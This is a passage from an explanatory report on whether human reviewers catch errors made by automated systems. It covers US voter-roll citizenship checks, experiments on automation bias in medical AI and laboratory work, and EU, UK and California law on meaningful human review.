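The 578 confirmed citizens account for about one in 31,000 Texas registrations, but more than one in five of the people flagged. The two rates are so far apart because very few noncitizens are on the roll for SAVE to find.

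Suppose a system flags every noncitizen and wrongly flags one citizen in 10,000. On a roll of 18 million voters that includes 2,000 noncitizens, it would flag those 2,000 and about 1,800 citizens. It would classify 99.99 percent of voters correctly, but 47 percent of its flags would be wrong. Mistakes are common among the flagged voters because noncitizens are so rare on the roll. Rarity has the opposite effect when skin cancer software clears moles, since it makes the software's mistakes look rare among the cleared patients.

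SAVE flagged 0.015 percent of Texas registrations, so the state can conclude that its roll is not full of noncitizens. But a county about to cancel a registration needs to know how often flags are wrong, and one in five is far too often to cancel without checking.

The average over all voters also doesn't show which voters the errors affect most. SAVE rarely has trouble with people born in the United States. If a hypothetical one million Texas voters were naturalised or had citizenship through their parents, and all 578 errors fell on them, their risk would be about one in 1,700.

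### What the 98 percent measures

USCIS reported to Congress that SAVE's accuracy fell from 99 percent in 2024 to 98 percent in 2025. It also cut its accuracy target from 99 to 97 percent. The agency said this was because cases had become more complex and it had lost many experienced employees. The Washington Times took the change to mean that SAVE was wrongly flagging thousands of citizens.

The 98 percent figure measures how often employees reached the right answer when they checked a case by hand. It can't be the share of voters whom SAVE classified correctly, because a 2 percent error rate among the 60 million registrations checked by that spring would mean 1.2 million mistakes, and SAVE had flagged only about 24,000 potential noncitizens. If those manual checks are the later review stages that a search by Social Security number skips, which seems likely, the figure doesn't measure the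 accuracy of bulk searches of voter rolls. The groups suing over SAVE point out that the government has not released an error rate for those searches. No one has published an estimate of how many noncitizens SAVE wrongly confirmed as citizens.

USCIS' main defence is that a flag only means SAVE couldn't confirm a voter's citizenship. Brian Broderick, who leads its verification division, said that if SAVE can't verify someone's citizenship, "it's up to you" to decide whether the person belongs on the roll. The agreement Texas signed supports him, because it requires the state to do additional verification before asking voters for proof of citizenship. On this view, the errors in Missouri and Texas occurred because the states treated "not confirmed" as "probably not a citizen".

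This is partly fair, since the same tool did much less harm in Utah. But Broderick has also said that people whom SAVE flags as noncitizens are referred to the Department of Homeland Security for possible criminal investigation, and by March 2026 there had been more than 20,000 referrals. A state that checks every name carefully can protect a citizen's registration, but federal investigators may already have that citizen's name.

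### For and against using it

State officials have a real problem to solve, because most states ask people only to swear that they are citizens when they register, and clerks sometimes register people whose forms say they are not. Older methods of finding noncitizens were worse than the federal database, SAVE. In 2019, Texas announced 95,000 potential noncitizens based on outdated data, and many turned out to be naturalised citizens (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Nelson called SAVE "a critically important data set" in the same letter in which she questioned its accuracy. Missouri's secretary of state, Hoskins, says in *Ferreting Out Ineligible Voters is Like Climbing a Mountain* that voters approved a constitutional amendment in 2024 that lets only citizens vote, and that he has had to rely on other agencies' data since his subpoena power lapsed.

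Defenders also argue that mistakes are easy to fix. Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, said people only need to show proof of citizenship to restore their registration immediately. That is true for someone who has a valid passport and knows about the cancellation. But a survey cited by Michigan Public found that 7 percent of adult citizens in Texas, and 12 percent of those under 30, do not have easy access to proof of citizenship. A person who never opened the letter may discover the problem only at the polling station.

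The critics' strongest argument is about the order of the steps. Several clerks, including Lennon, say they would welcome accurate data on noncitizens, but they object to making voters prove something that another government office already has on file. Some critics also argue that noncitizen voting is too rare to justify the searches at all. The low numbers support the claim that it is rare. In September 2026, federal prosecutors in northern Texas charged seven people with illegal voting or false claims of citizenship, according to Boston 25 News' *Federal charges announced in Texas are part of broader Trump focus*. It is unclear whether SAVE identified any of them. However, rarity alone is not a reason to leave known errors on a roll if officials can correct them without removing citizens.

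### The courts and the 2026 election

On 22 June 2026, federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan in Washington blocked the expanded version of SAVE. She found that the government had broken privacy and administrative law by combining the data, and that states were removing citizens because of inaccurate information. Another judge then restored access for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio under an earlier settlement. Neither ruling stopped Texas from investigating the people it had already flagged.

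The Supreme Court suspended Sooknanan's order on 25 September, with three justices dissenting, so states could use the expanded SAVE again while the case continues. The Court has not decided whether the expansion was legal. Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that, by the government's count, SAVE had by then checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens.

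The ruling came less than six weeks before the election on 3 November. Federal law forbids states to remove voters "systematically" in the last 90 days before a federal election, although the administration argues that this should not protect noncitizens. The majority stressed that individual inquiries are still allowed in that period, and that the blocked order had prevented the government from using SAVE for those inquiries. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens. The distinction between systematic removals and individual inquiries is hard to apply to SAVE, because a county may investigate voters one at a time from a list produced by a bulk search.

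News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported five weeks before the election that no purges had been large enough to affect it meaningfully, and that experts expected the ruling to have a limited immediate impact. A cancelled registration could still keep an individual citizen from voting. Texas ordered the reinstatement of the citizens it had identified, but any citizen among the roughly 2,000 other people whose registrations counties had cancelled would have had to bring proof of citizenship to an elections office or the polling place to vote.

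## Experiments on whether reviewers catch machine errors

Election staff in Boone County realised that a voter had been wrongly flagged as a noncitizen because one of them had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony. Reviewers rarely have knowledge like that. They usually see the software's answer and some of the evidence behind it, and nobody finds out whether they judged correctly. In experiments, researchers know the right answer to every case, so they can plant errors and count how many the reviewers find.

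Whether pairing a reviewer with software helps depends on the comparison. A hospital deciding whether to let software clear cases alone needs to know whether the software makes fewer mistakes with a reviewer than without one. A hospital deciding whether to give its staff the software needs to compare assisted staff with unassisted staff. Assisted staff can make fewer mistakes than unassisted staff but more than the software alone, or the reverse.

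### An AI that failed over 40 recordings

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when a diagnostic AI begins to fail. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI also classified each recording, and the researchers told participants that it had been 96 percent accurate in validation. But they had edited its classifications by hand so that it was right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

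While the AI was working well, the participants got 81 percent right, so they would have done better to accept every verdict. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they got 58 percent right. Since there were only two possible answers, they agreed with the AI the other 42 percent of the time. They would have made some of those mistakes without any AI, but once its accuracy had dropped to 60 percent or less, they did worse than physicians judging the same sounds unaided.

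Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. This was despite an extra clue in the last block, where the on-screen picture of the heart sound came from a different recording.

Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, though experience made no difference to the results. Participants had no patient to examine, and the published procedure mentions no feedback on their answers, so they could check the AI only against their own hearing. A real system's failures would probably be harder to notice, perhaps affecting only some patients, but they might also develop more slowly, giving doctors more time to become suspicious.

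### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A common proposal for keeping reviewers alert is to make them judge the case before they see the machine's answer, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned 24 of their 48 participants to work this way. These participants classified each heart sound and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's classification and could change their answer. The other 24 saw the AI's classification first.

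In the last block, people who had judged before seeing the AI's verdict got 52 percent correct, about what guessing would give, while those who had seen the verdict first got 65 percent. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance. The published averages and spreads imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of judging first that runs from about 27 points worse to 2 points better. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, but fairly good evidence that it did not help much here.

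The participants' confidence ratings suggest a reason. As the AI got worse, the people who judged first became less confident in their initial answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI fell more slowly. They seem to have taken the growing disagreement as a sign that they were wrong themselves, perhaps because of the 96 percent figure they heard at the start. Schlicker and colleagues call this interpretation tentative.

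The answers doctors give before seeing the AI's could still be useful if someone other than the reviewer looked at them. Suppose unaided doctors are right 75 percent of the time (an invented figure) and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Their first answers would match the AI's on 70 percent of recordings when the AI is 90 percent accurate, and on 25 percent when it is always wrong. A hospital that logged first answers could see that drop even if no individual doctor noticed it. Judging first may also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, although it takes longer.

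### Physicians who saw the outcomes

Physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) had much better evidence against the machine, because they learned what happened to every patient. In the first experiment, 105 physicians each decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in each group 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it.

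Another 118 physicians took part in a second experiment, in which the drug did nothing and 70 percent of patients recovered either way. At the end of each experiment, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group:

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
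| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, because of the wrong label, about ten of the 30 "less sensitive" patients did not receive a drug that the physicians would have given them under the other label. About five of those ten would have recovered only with the drug.

The physicians' choices partly hid the error. A physician who treats 27 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients sees only three untreated ones, too few to judge the drug's effect. But this can't fully explain the error. With the useless drug, the average physician left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and could see that most of them recovered anyway. The physicians still rated the drug at 47 out of 100 for that group.

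Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels could have been reasonable, because doctors learn to follow established classifications and these participants knew nothing else about the disease. Every patient had a label, and all the labels supposedly came from an AI, so the experiments can't show whether the AI source mattered. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistake with labels that the researchers had not attributed to AI. The physicians' general opinion of AI also did not affect how they prescribed. The problem may therefore apply to any official-looking label, including one from a fixed rule.

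### Automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of the bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

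| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of this gap exists because the right suggestions helped, so the wrong ones did less harm than a reader might infer from the table. The suggestions also didn't come from a real AI, and a clinic would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong 30 percent of the time. In MASAI, where the AI was real and much more accurate, radiologists who used it found more cancers.

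Training people to evaluate AI output critically doesn't seem to be enough to protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included such training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 percent, while the group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases they were in, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

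Another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, did compare their accuracy with and without AI advice. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they were much less accurate with wrong advice than with none, while correct advice helped them a great deal. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that AI explanations don't consistently help and can increase trust in wrong answers.

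Experience partly protected the radiologists from automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found much less of this bias among more senior trainees in breast imaging, but it had only 20 participants, who read descriptions instead of looking at images.

### Overruling a model that was right

Reviewers can also do damage by disagreeing with the machine too often. The clearest example comes from *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?* (2021), in which laboratory staff in New South Wales supervised a neural network that looked for wrong blood in tube, an error in which a tube contains blood from someone other than the patient named on the label. The network compared a patient's current and previous results for six blood tests. The researchers simulated the errors by swapping results between patients in half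 of the cases.

Fifty-one volunteers each reviewed ten sets of results, for 510 reviews in total. They saw the figures, the model's prediction and its confidence, and they knew the model was about 92 percent accurate.

| | Model alone | Model supervised by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 81.2% |
| Swapped samples recognised | 90.6% | 73.7% |
| Correct samples recognised | 94.5% | 88.6% |

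The model made 38 mistakes, and the staff corrected eight of them. Their final accuracy was 81.2 percent, so they must also have wrongly overruled the model on about 66 of the 472 sets that it had classified correctly. This accuracy was not clearly better than the 77.8 percent that laboratory staff had achieved without AI in an earlier study, *Identifying mislabelled samples*. Some volunteers may have been more inclined to disagree with the model because they felt they were competing with it.

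The error rate of 50 percent was useful for training the model, but it makes the experiment a poor guide to a working laboratory. In the podcast interview *A machine learning model for the routine detection of wrong blood*, Farrell (2023) puts the real rate at around 0.03 percent. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* gives a rate of about one sample in 1,000 and describes even that as an underestimate. At 0.03 percent, 100,000 tubes would include 30 with the wrong patient's blood. The model would find 27 of them but also flag about 5,500 correct tubes, so only about one flag in 200 would be right.

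Half of the volunteers' cases contained an error, whereas laboratory staff might come across a handful in a year. The error rate also affects reviewers, who will be more ready to see an error if they expect one in every other case and may stop looking if they almost never meet one. The experiment shows that the staff were worse than the model at telling swapped results from genuine ones on the same figures, but not how often they would overrule the model in routine work.

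Two later studies built on the experiment, but neither repeated its comparison between the supervised model and the model alone. In *Explainability does not improve biochemistry staff trust in artificial intelligence-based decision support* (2022), staff reviewed 1,590 sets of results, and half of the staff also saw explanations for the model's predictions. The model was more accurate than the staff, who agreed with it 83.3 percent of the time with explanations and 81.8 percent without, and were equally accurate either way.

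The other study, *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection* (2023), tested a new model on real blood counts. Over 22 weeks, the model scored 38,187 results that had already passed the laboratory's usual checks, and staff investigated the five most suspicious each week. They found the wrong blood in 12 of the 110 tubes they investigated.

### Too little information or time

In that live test, staff had more information than the figures the model used. They tested the blood group and other markers on the red cells, which could show whether the blood belonged to the patient. Without this step, the laboratory could not have told the 12 real errors from the 98 false alarms. The volunteers in the 2021 experiment had no such test, nor could they check the label or phone the person who drew the blood, as they could have in practice.

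Missing information can look like automation bias, because in both cases the reviewer accepts a wrong answer. But warning reviewers to be more critical won't help if they have nothing to check the answer against, and may lead them to overrule correct answers at random. The heart-sound participants lacked another kind of information, a warning that the AI's accuracy had fallen. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, uses the term "invisible automation" for cases where organisations do not keep people aware of what their automated systems are doing. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to watch for changes in accuracy, because they can see results for many patients at once.

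These experiments did not test reviewers in a hurry. The heart-sound participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, and the physicians in Pakistan had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, so time pressure like Cigna's alleged 1.2 seconds per claim can't explain their mistakes. Reviewers under such pressure would probably do worse.

### When a reviewer lowers the error rate

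The largest summary of this research is Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as finding that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although the difference disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023. The combination usually beat both when the people were better than the AI, but adding people usually made the results worse when the AI was better.

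The first pattern appears in the blood-tube experiment and in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 50 physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model scored 76 percent, those without it scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. It is unclear from the scores whether the physicians rejected the model's answers or never asked for them. The heart-sound experiment only partly fits the second pattern, because physicians did better than the failing AI but would have done better still without it.

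Recent studies with more encouraging results mostly show that software helps reviewers, not that reviewers improve on the software. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt claims met the legal requirements for a court to rule against someone who had not responded. With an AI assistant that cited its sources, their accuracy rose by 6 percent and they needed over 25 percent less time. They made 62 percent fewer errors about the balance owed and 48 percent fewer about the debtor's address. The citations seem to have been more useful than the explanations in the blood-tube study, perhaps because a reviewer can check a cited balance or address against the document.

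In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts corrected an AI's scoring of arousals, which are brief disturbances in a patient's sleep. The experts often came closer than the AI to the right number of arousals, which matters for diagnosis, but were typically no better at identifying individual ones. The total can be right even if some individual judgments are wrong, because a missed arousal and a false one cancel out. At least one expert relied too heavily on the AI and left its false alarms in place.

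People also still do better than machines at some tasks. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a study in which trained health professionals were better than GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from 2023, at recognising blood samples contaminated with fluid from a drip.

Whether a reviewer lowers the error rate comes down to three numbers: the machine's error rate (e), the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects (c), and the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils (s). The reviewer helps if

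e × c > (1 − e) × s

In the blood-tube experiment, the staff corrected 21 percent of the model's wrong answers and made 14 percent of its right ones wrong. If those shares stayed the same, the model would have to be wrong 40 percent of the time for the staff to remove as many errors as they added. A much better reviewer, who corrected 80 percent of wrong answers and spoiled only 1 percent of right ones, would remove more errors than they added only if the model was wrong in more than about 1.2 percent of cases.

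In these experiments, adding a reviewer lowered error when the machine was performing badly or the reviewer could get new evidence, as with the blood group tests. It made little difference for individual sleep arousals. It raised error when the machine was clearly better than the reviewer and the reviewer had only the same evidence.

The formula treats every mistake as equally serious, which is often wrong. Dermatologists who checked the skin cancer software's discharges overturned 754 of them and found seven cancers. Most of the dermatologists' mistakes led to an unnecessary appointment, whereas the software would have sent patients with cancer home. A simple count of errors ignores this difference, so by that measure the dermatologists did far more harm than good.

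## What the law counts as human review

The reviewers in those experiments all took part in the decision, and some made it worse. Laws on automated decisions mostly address whether a person took part, and only some also address what that person was able to do. The EU and the UK have general rules on this, and California adopted a rule for employers in September 2026. None of these rules governed what happened in Michigan or at Cigna, but those cases are a useful test of how much such laws would cover.

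### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive information.

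Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation can argue that it doesn't apply when an employee confirms the computer's answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder to argue in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The CJEU went through the three conditions in Article 22:

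1. There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. A computer produced the score, so the score met this condition, whatever happened at the bank afterwards.
3. The effect must be legal or similarly significant. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

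The Court held that calculating a credit score is already an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit. Its practical reason was that people like OQ would otherwise get no explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court also held that Article 22 is a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

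Not every score counts as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that this depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. If a bank regularly lends to people with low scores, the score might not count as a decision. Scoring that does count is not necessarily illegal, since a national law can authorise it if the law includes suitable safeguards.

### A flag that staff almost always follow

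A benefits office in the EU might use software that marks 1,000 claims a year as "suspected fraud". A caseworker opens each claim and decides whether to stop the payment, and 970 payments are stopped. On the SCHUFA reasoning, the flag itself may have been the decision, even if the office says a person made every one, because software produced the flag alone, losing a benefit is a significant effect, and 97 percent is close to "almost all cases".

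The main difference is that SCHUFA involved three parties, and part of the Court's argument depended on this. In the benefits office, the same body holds the flag and the reasons for it, so the claimant at least knows whom to ask. The broad reading of "decision" would still apply, and a court could well extend the judgment to the flag, but the question hasn't been settled.

The 97 percent is also weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than it looks. If 970 of the flags were correct, caseworkers who made no mistakes would have followed 970. The Court considered how heavily the banks relied on the score, not whether they were right to refuse. To test whether its caseworkers are really deciding, the office would have to see how they handle wrong flags, for instance by flagging some claims it knows are honest. If they stopped 97 percent of those claims too, that would show they were following the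 flags without deciding for themselves.

Article 22 helps less when software clears a case. A patient whom software discharges from an urgent cancer pathway is probably subject to a significant decision, and could rely on the article. But the right belongs to the person the decision is about. If a hospital's software removes an infection flag too early, the main victim may be the next patient in the room, and the software made no decision about that patient. The lost orders in Spokane fit the article's wording even less, because the software failed to match an order to a location, which is hard to call a decision about the patient.

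### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone in most circumstances, provided they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The regulator describes the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

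The old restrictions still largely apply to health data. An NHS hospital that lets software discharge patients without a doctor's review would need either the patients' explicit consent or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest.

The Act also defines "solely". A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so a signature is no longer enough to escape the rules. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator, which became the Information Commission in September 2026, explains what it expects of the person involved in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). UK law doesn't govern the cases on the right, but they illustrate how a reviewer can fall short:

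| What the reviewer should do or have | Where this was missing or in doubt |
|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Missouri suspended voters before anyone had confirmed the flags |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Michigan's staff had to apply the same logic trees as the software |
| Have discretion and authority to change the decision | naviHealth allegedly disciplined staff who strayed from the predicted length of stay |
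| Understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Participants in the heart-sound experiment relied on an accuracy figure that no longer held |
| Take the relevant data into account | Cigna's doctors saw no patient records, according to former employees |

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case. The ICO rules out occasional spot checks because no human is involved in the unchecked decisions. Human involvement in designing the system doesn't count as review either. The review also has to happen before the decision takes effect, but ICE's manual check of résumés happened afterward.

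By this standard, randomly auditing auto-cleared cases does not turn them into human decisions, even though it may be the best way to find out how often the software is wrong. That seems right, because if a hospital re-examines 2 percent of the patients its software discharged, the other 98 percent still got their answer from the software alone. The UK rules make it easier for organisations to admit that such decisions are automated. A ban gives them a strong incentive to add a token reviewer, whereas legal automation lets them spend that money on auditing. But the UK safeguards rely heavily on people challenging decisions, and someone whose cancer the software has classified as benign has no reason to do so.

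The guidance also covers sorting cases. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of hospital software that predicts how urgent each patient's condition is and ranks patients accordingly. Without meaningful human involvement, this counts as automated decision-making. Automated routing can therefore be a significant decision in itself, even if every patient eventually sees a doctor.

It is less clear whether the rules cover simple software. The ICO says a system can be covered without using AI, but its guidance excludes software that only applies a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. Michigan's MiDAS would probably be covered, because it drew conclusions about whether people had committed fraud. Cigna's PxDx looks more like the payment card example. If the ICO keeps this exclusion, some systems could fall outside the rules because they are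 so simple. EPIC, a US privacy group, objects more broadly that the guidance addresses an "extremely narrow" area.

None of this guidance appears to be final yet. The consultation closed in May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still refers to its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

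### Overseers under the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR regulates decisions about individuals, whereas the EU AI Act regulates systems. The Act applies only to software that "infers" how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes systems that just carry out rules written by people. PxDx, MiDAS and the potassium rules at Çanakkale would therefore probably fall outside the Act, while AI that classifies moles or mammograms would fall within it.

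The oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used to assess people for public benefits, to hire or dismiss them, or to triage emergency patients, as well as AI in many regulated products. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect most clinical AI to be high-risk.

Article 14 is about what the provider, usually the developer, must build. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. In particular, the provider has to enable the overseer to:

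- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer, such as a hospital or public agency, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep logs and suspend use if the system appears to present a serious risk. Breaking these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt and colleagues. They cite a survey in which only 26 percent of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

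The hospitals now have more time to meet the high-risk duties, which were due in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

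It is unclear whether Articles 14 and 26 protect someone whose case never reaches the overseer. An overseer can hardly reverse an output "in any particular situation" without knowing that the situation exists. A strict reader could conclude that a provider may not build a system that hides its clearances from its overseers.

But the Act doesn't require a person to examine every output. This seems deliberate, because Article 14 does require review of each case for only one kind of system. When software identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, generally no one may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. So a hospital could probably let high-risk software clear cases, provided someone can watch the system as a whole and stop it.

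Monitoring the system as a whole still requires information about the auto-cleared cases, so the duty to monitor is a good legal argument for checking some of them, although neither article mentions a random sample or sets a minimum number. No court could have settled this yet, because the duties don't apply until the end of 2027.

### California's rule on firing

California's SB 947 has a narrower scope but is more specific about the reviewer's task. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, claimed in his office's press release, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), that it would be the first such law in the nation.

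Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision. A fired employee must receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output. The employee can also ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

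"Corroborate" is a better instruction than "review" because it requires evidence. But the law lets the reviewer rely on the same data the software used. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a packer for working too slowly. A reviewer who checks the score against the scanner records can catch a calculation error, but won't discover that the scanner was broken for two weeks. To find that out, the reviewer would have to talk to a supervisor or a colleague, which the law allows but doesn't require.

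Once somebody has shown that an employer used such a system, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, which must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Such a rule would have greatly helped the patients suing Cigna. But the clause is clumsily drafted. It applies once software has made a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although legislators replaced "deactivation" with "termination" almost everywhere else. An employer could therefore argue that the burden doesn't shift when it fires someone.

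Other amendments weakened the bill. According to the history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), legislators removed a worker's right to sue for damages and replaced the right to a copy of 12 months of data with the right to a description. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors now enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though courts can add punitive damages. The law doesn't cover hiring or training. It also wouldn't have covered the wrong "experienced officer" label at ICE, even at a California employer, because nobody lost a job over it.

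### Whether requiring a reviewer does any good

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws requiring human oversight of algorithms can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required human input to be "meaningful". He objects to all three approaches.

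Policies that require human review have two problems. First, people can't do what the policies assume. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they accept bad outputs and override good ones, and training or explanations don't reliably fix this. Second, the requirement gives flawed systems legitimacy they haven't earned. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. That person is also easy to blame if something goes wrong, even though the agency chose the system and the vendor built it.

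Much of the experimental evidence supports the first step, but some does not. Reviewers who could get new evidence found errors, as with the blood group tests, and dermatologists who checked planned discharges found cancers that the software had missed. Green's conclusion therefore applies best to reviewers who have only the information the software used.

The second step is harder to test, because it depends on what organisations would have done without the reviewer. Cigna's case fits it well, because the company can point to a doctor's signature on each denial. But Michigan's agency made many of its fraud findings without a reviewer it could point to.

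The best defence of these laws is partly that they let people contest decisions, and it holds even if reviewers catch few errors in routine work. Someone who challenges a decision may bring evidence that neither the software nor the first reviewer had, and contested decisions are more likely to be wrong than average. Even the volunteers in the blood-tube experiment could help if they were reviewing complaints in which half the outputs were wrong. Being able to contest a decision doesn't help people who never learn of it, as happened in Michigan.

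A legal duty to involve a person also gives courts and regulators something to enforce. The judge in the Cigna case let part of it continue because the insurer had promised, and California law required, that a medical professional make the decision. In Michigan, the US Department of Labor found a violation because software was making the fraud findings. Neither had to establish first how many decisions were wrong, which outsiders often can't do.

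Finally, somebody needs the power to stop a system. Michigan's director switched off the automatic fraud findings after her staff told her they were too frequent, though this took almost two years. The St. Louis election board refused to suspend the voters on its list. The director and the board needed to notice that something was wrong overall and have the authority to act, but they didn't need to be good at spotting errors in hundreds of individual files.

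Green could accept most of this defence, because his alternative is institutional oversight. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm. The remaining disagreement is whether to require a reviewer for every decision when no such evidence exists. A reviewer who can examine the patient, phone the claimant or call up a missing record seems worth requiring anyway. But Green has the better argument when the reviewer sees only the software's answer and the data behind it.

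Neither the UK's rules nor California's laws on firing and health insurance require an organisation to test whether its reviewers catch errors. The AI Act comes closest. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a provider would struggle to show this without planting errors and counting how many the overseers find.

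## How to route cases to reviewers and audit the rest

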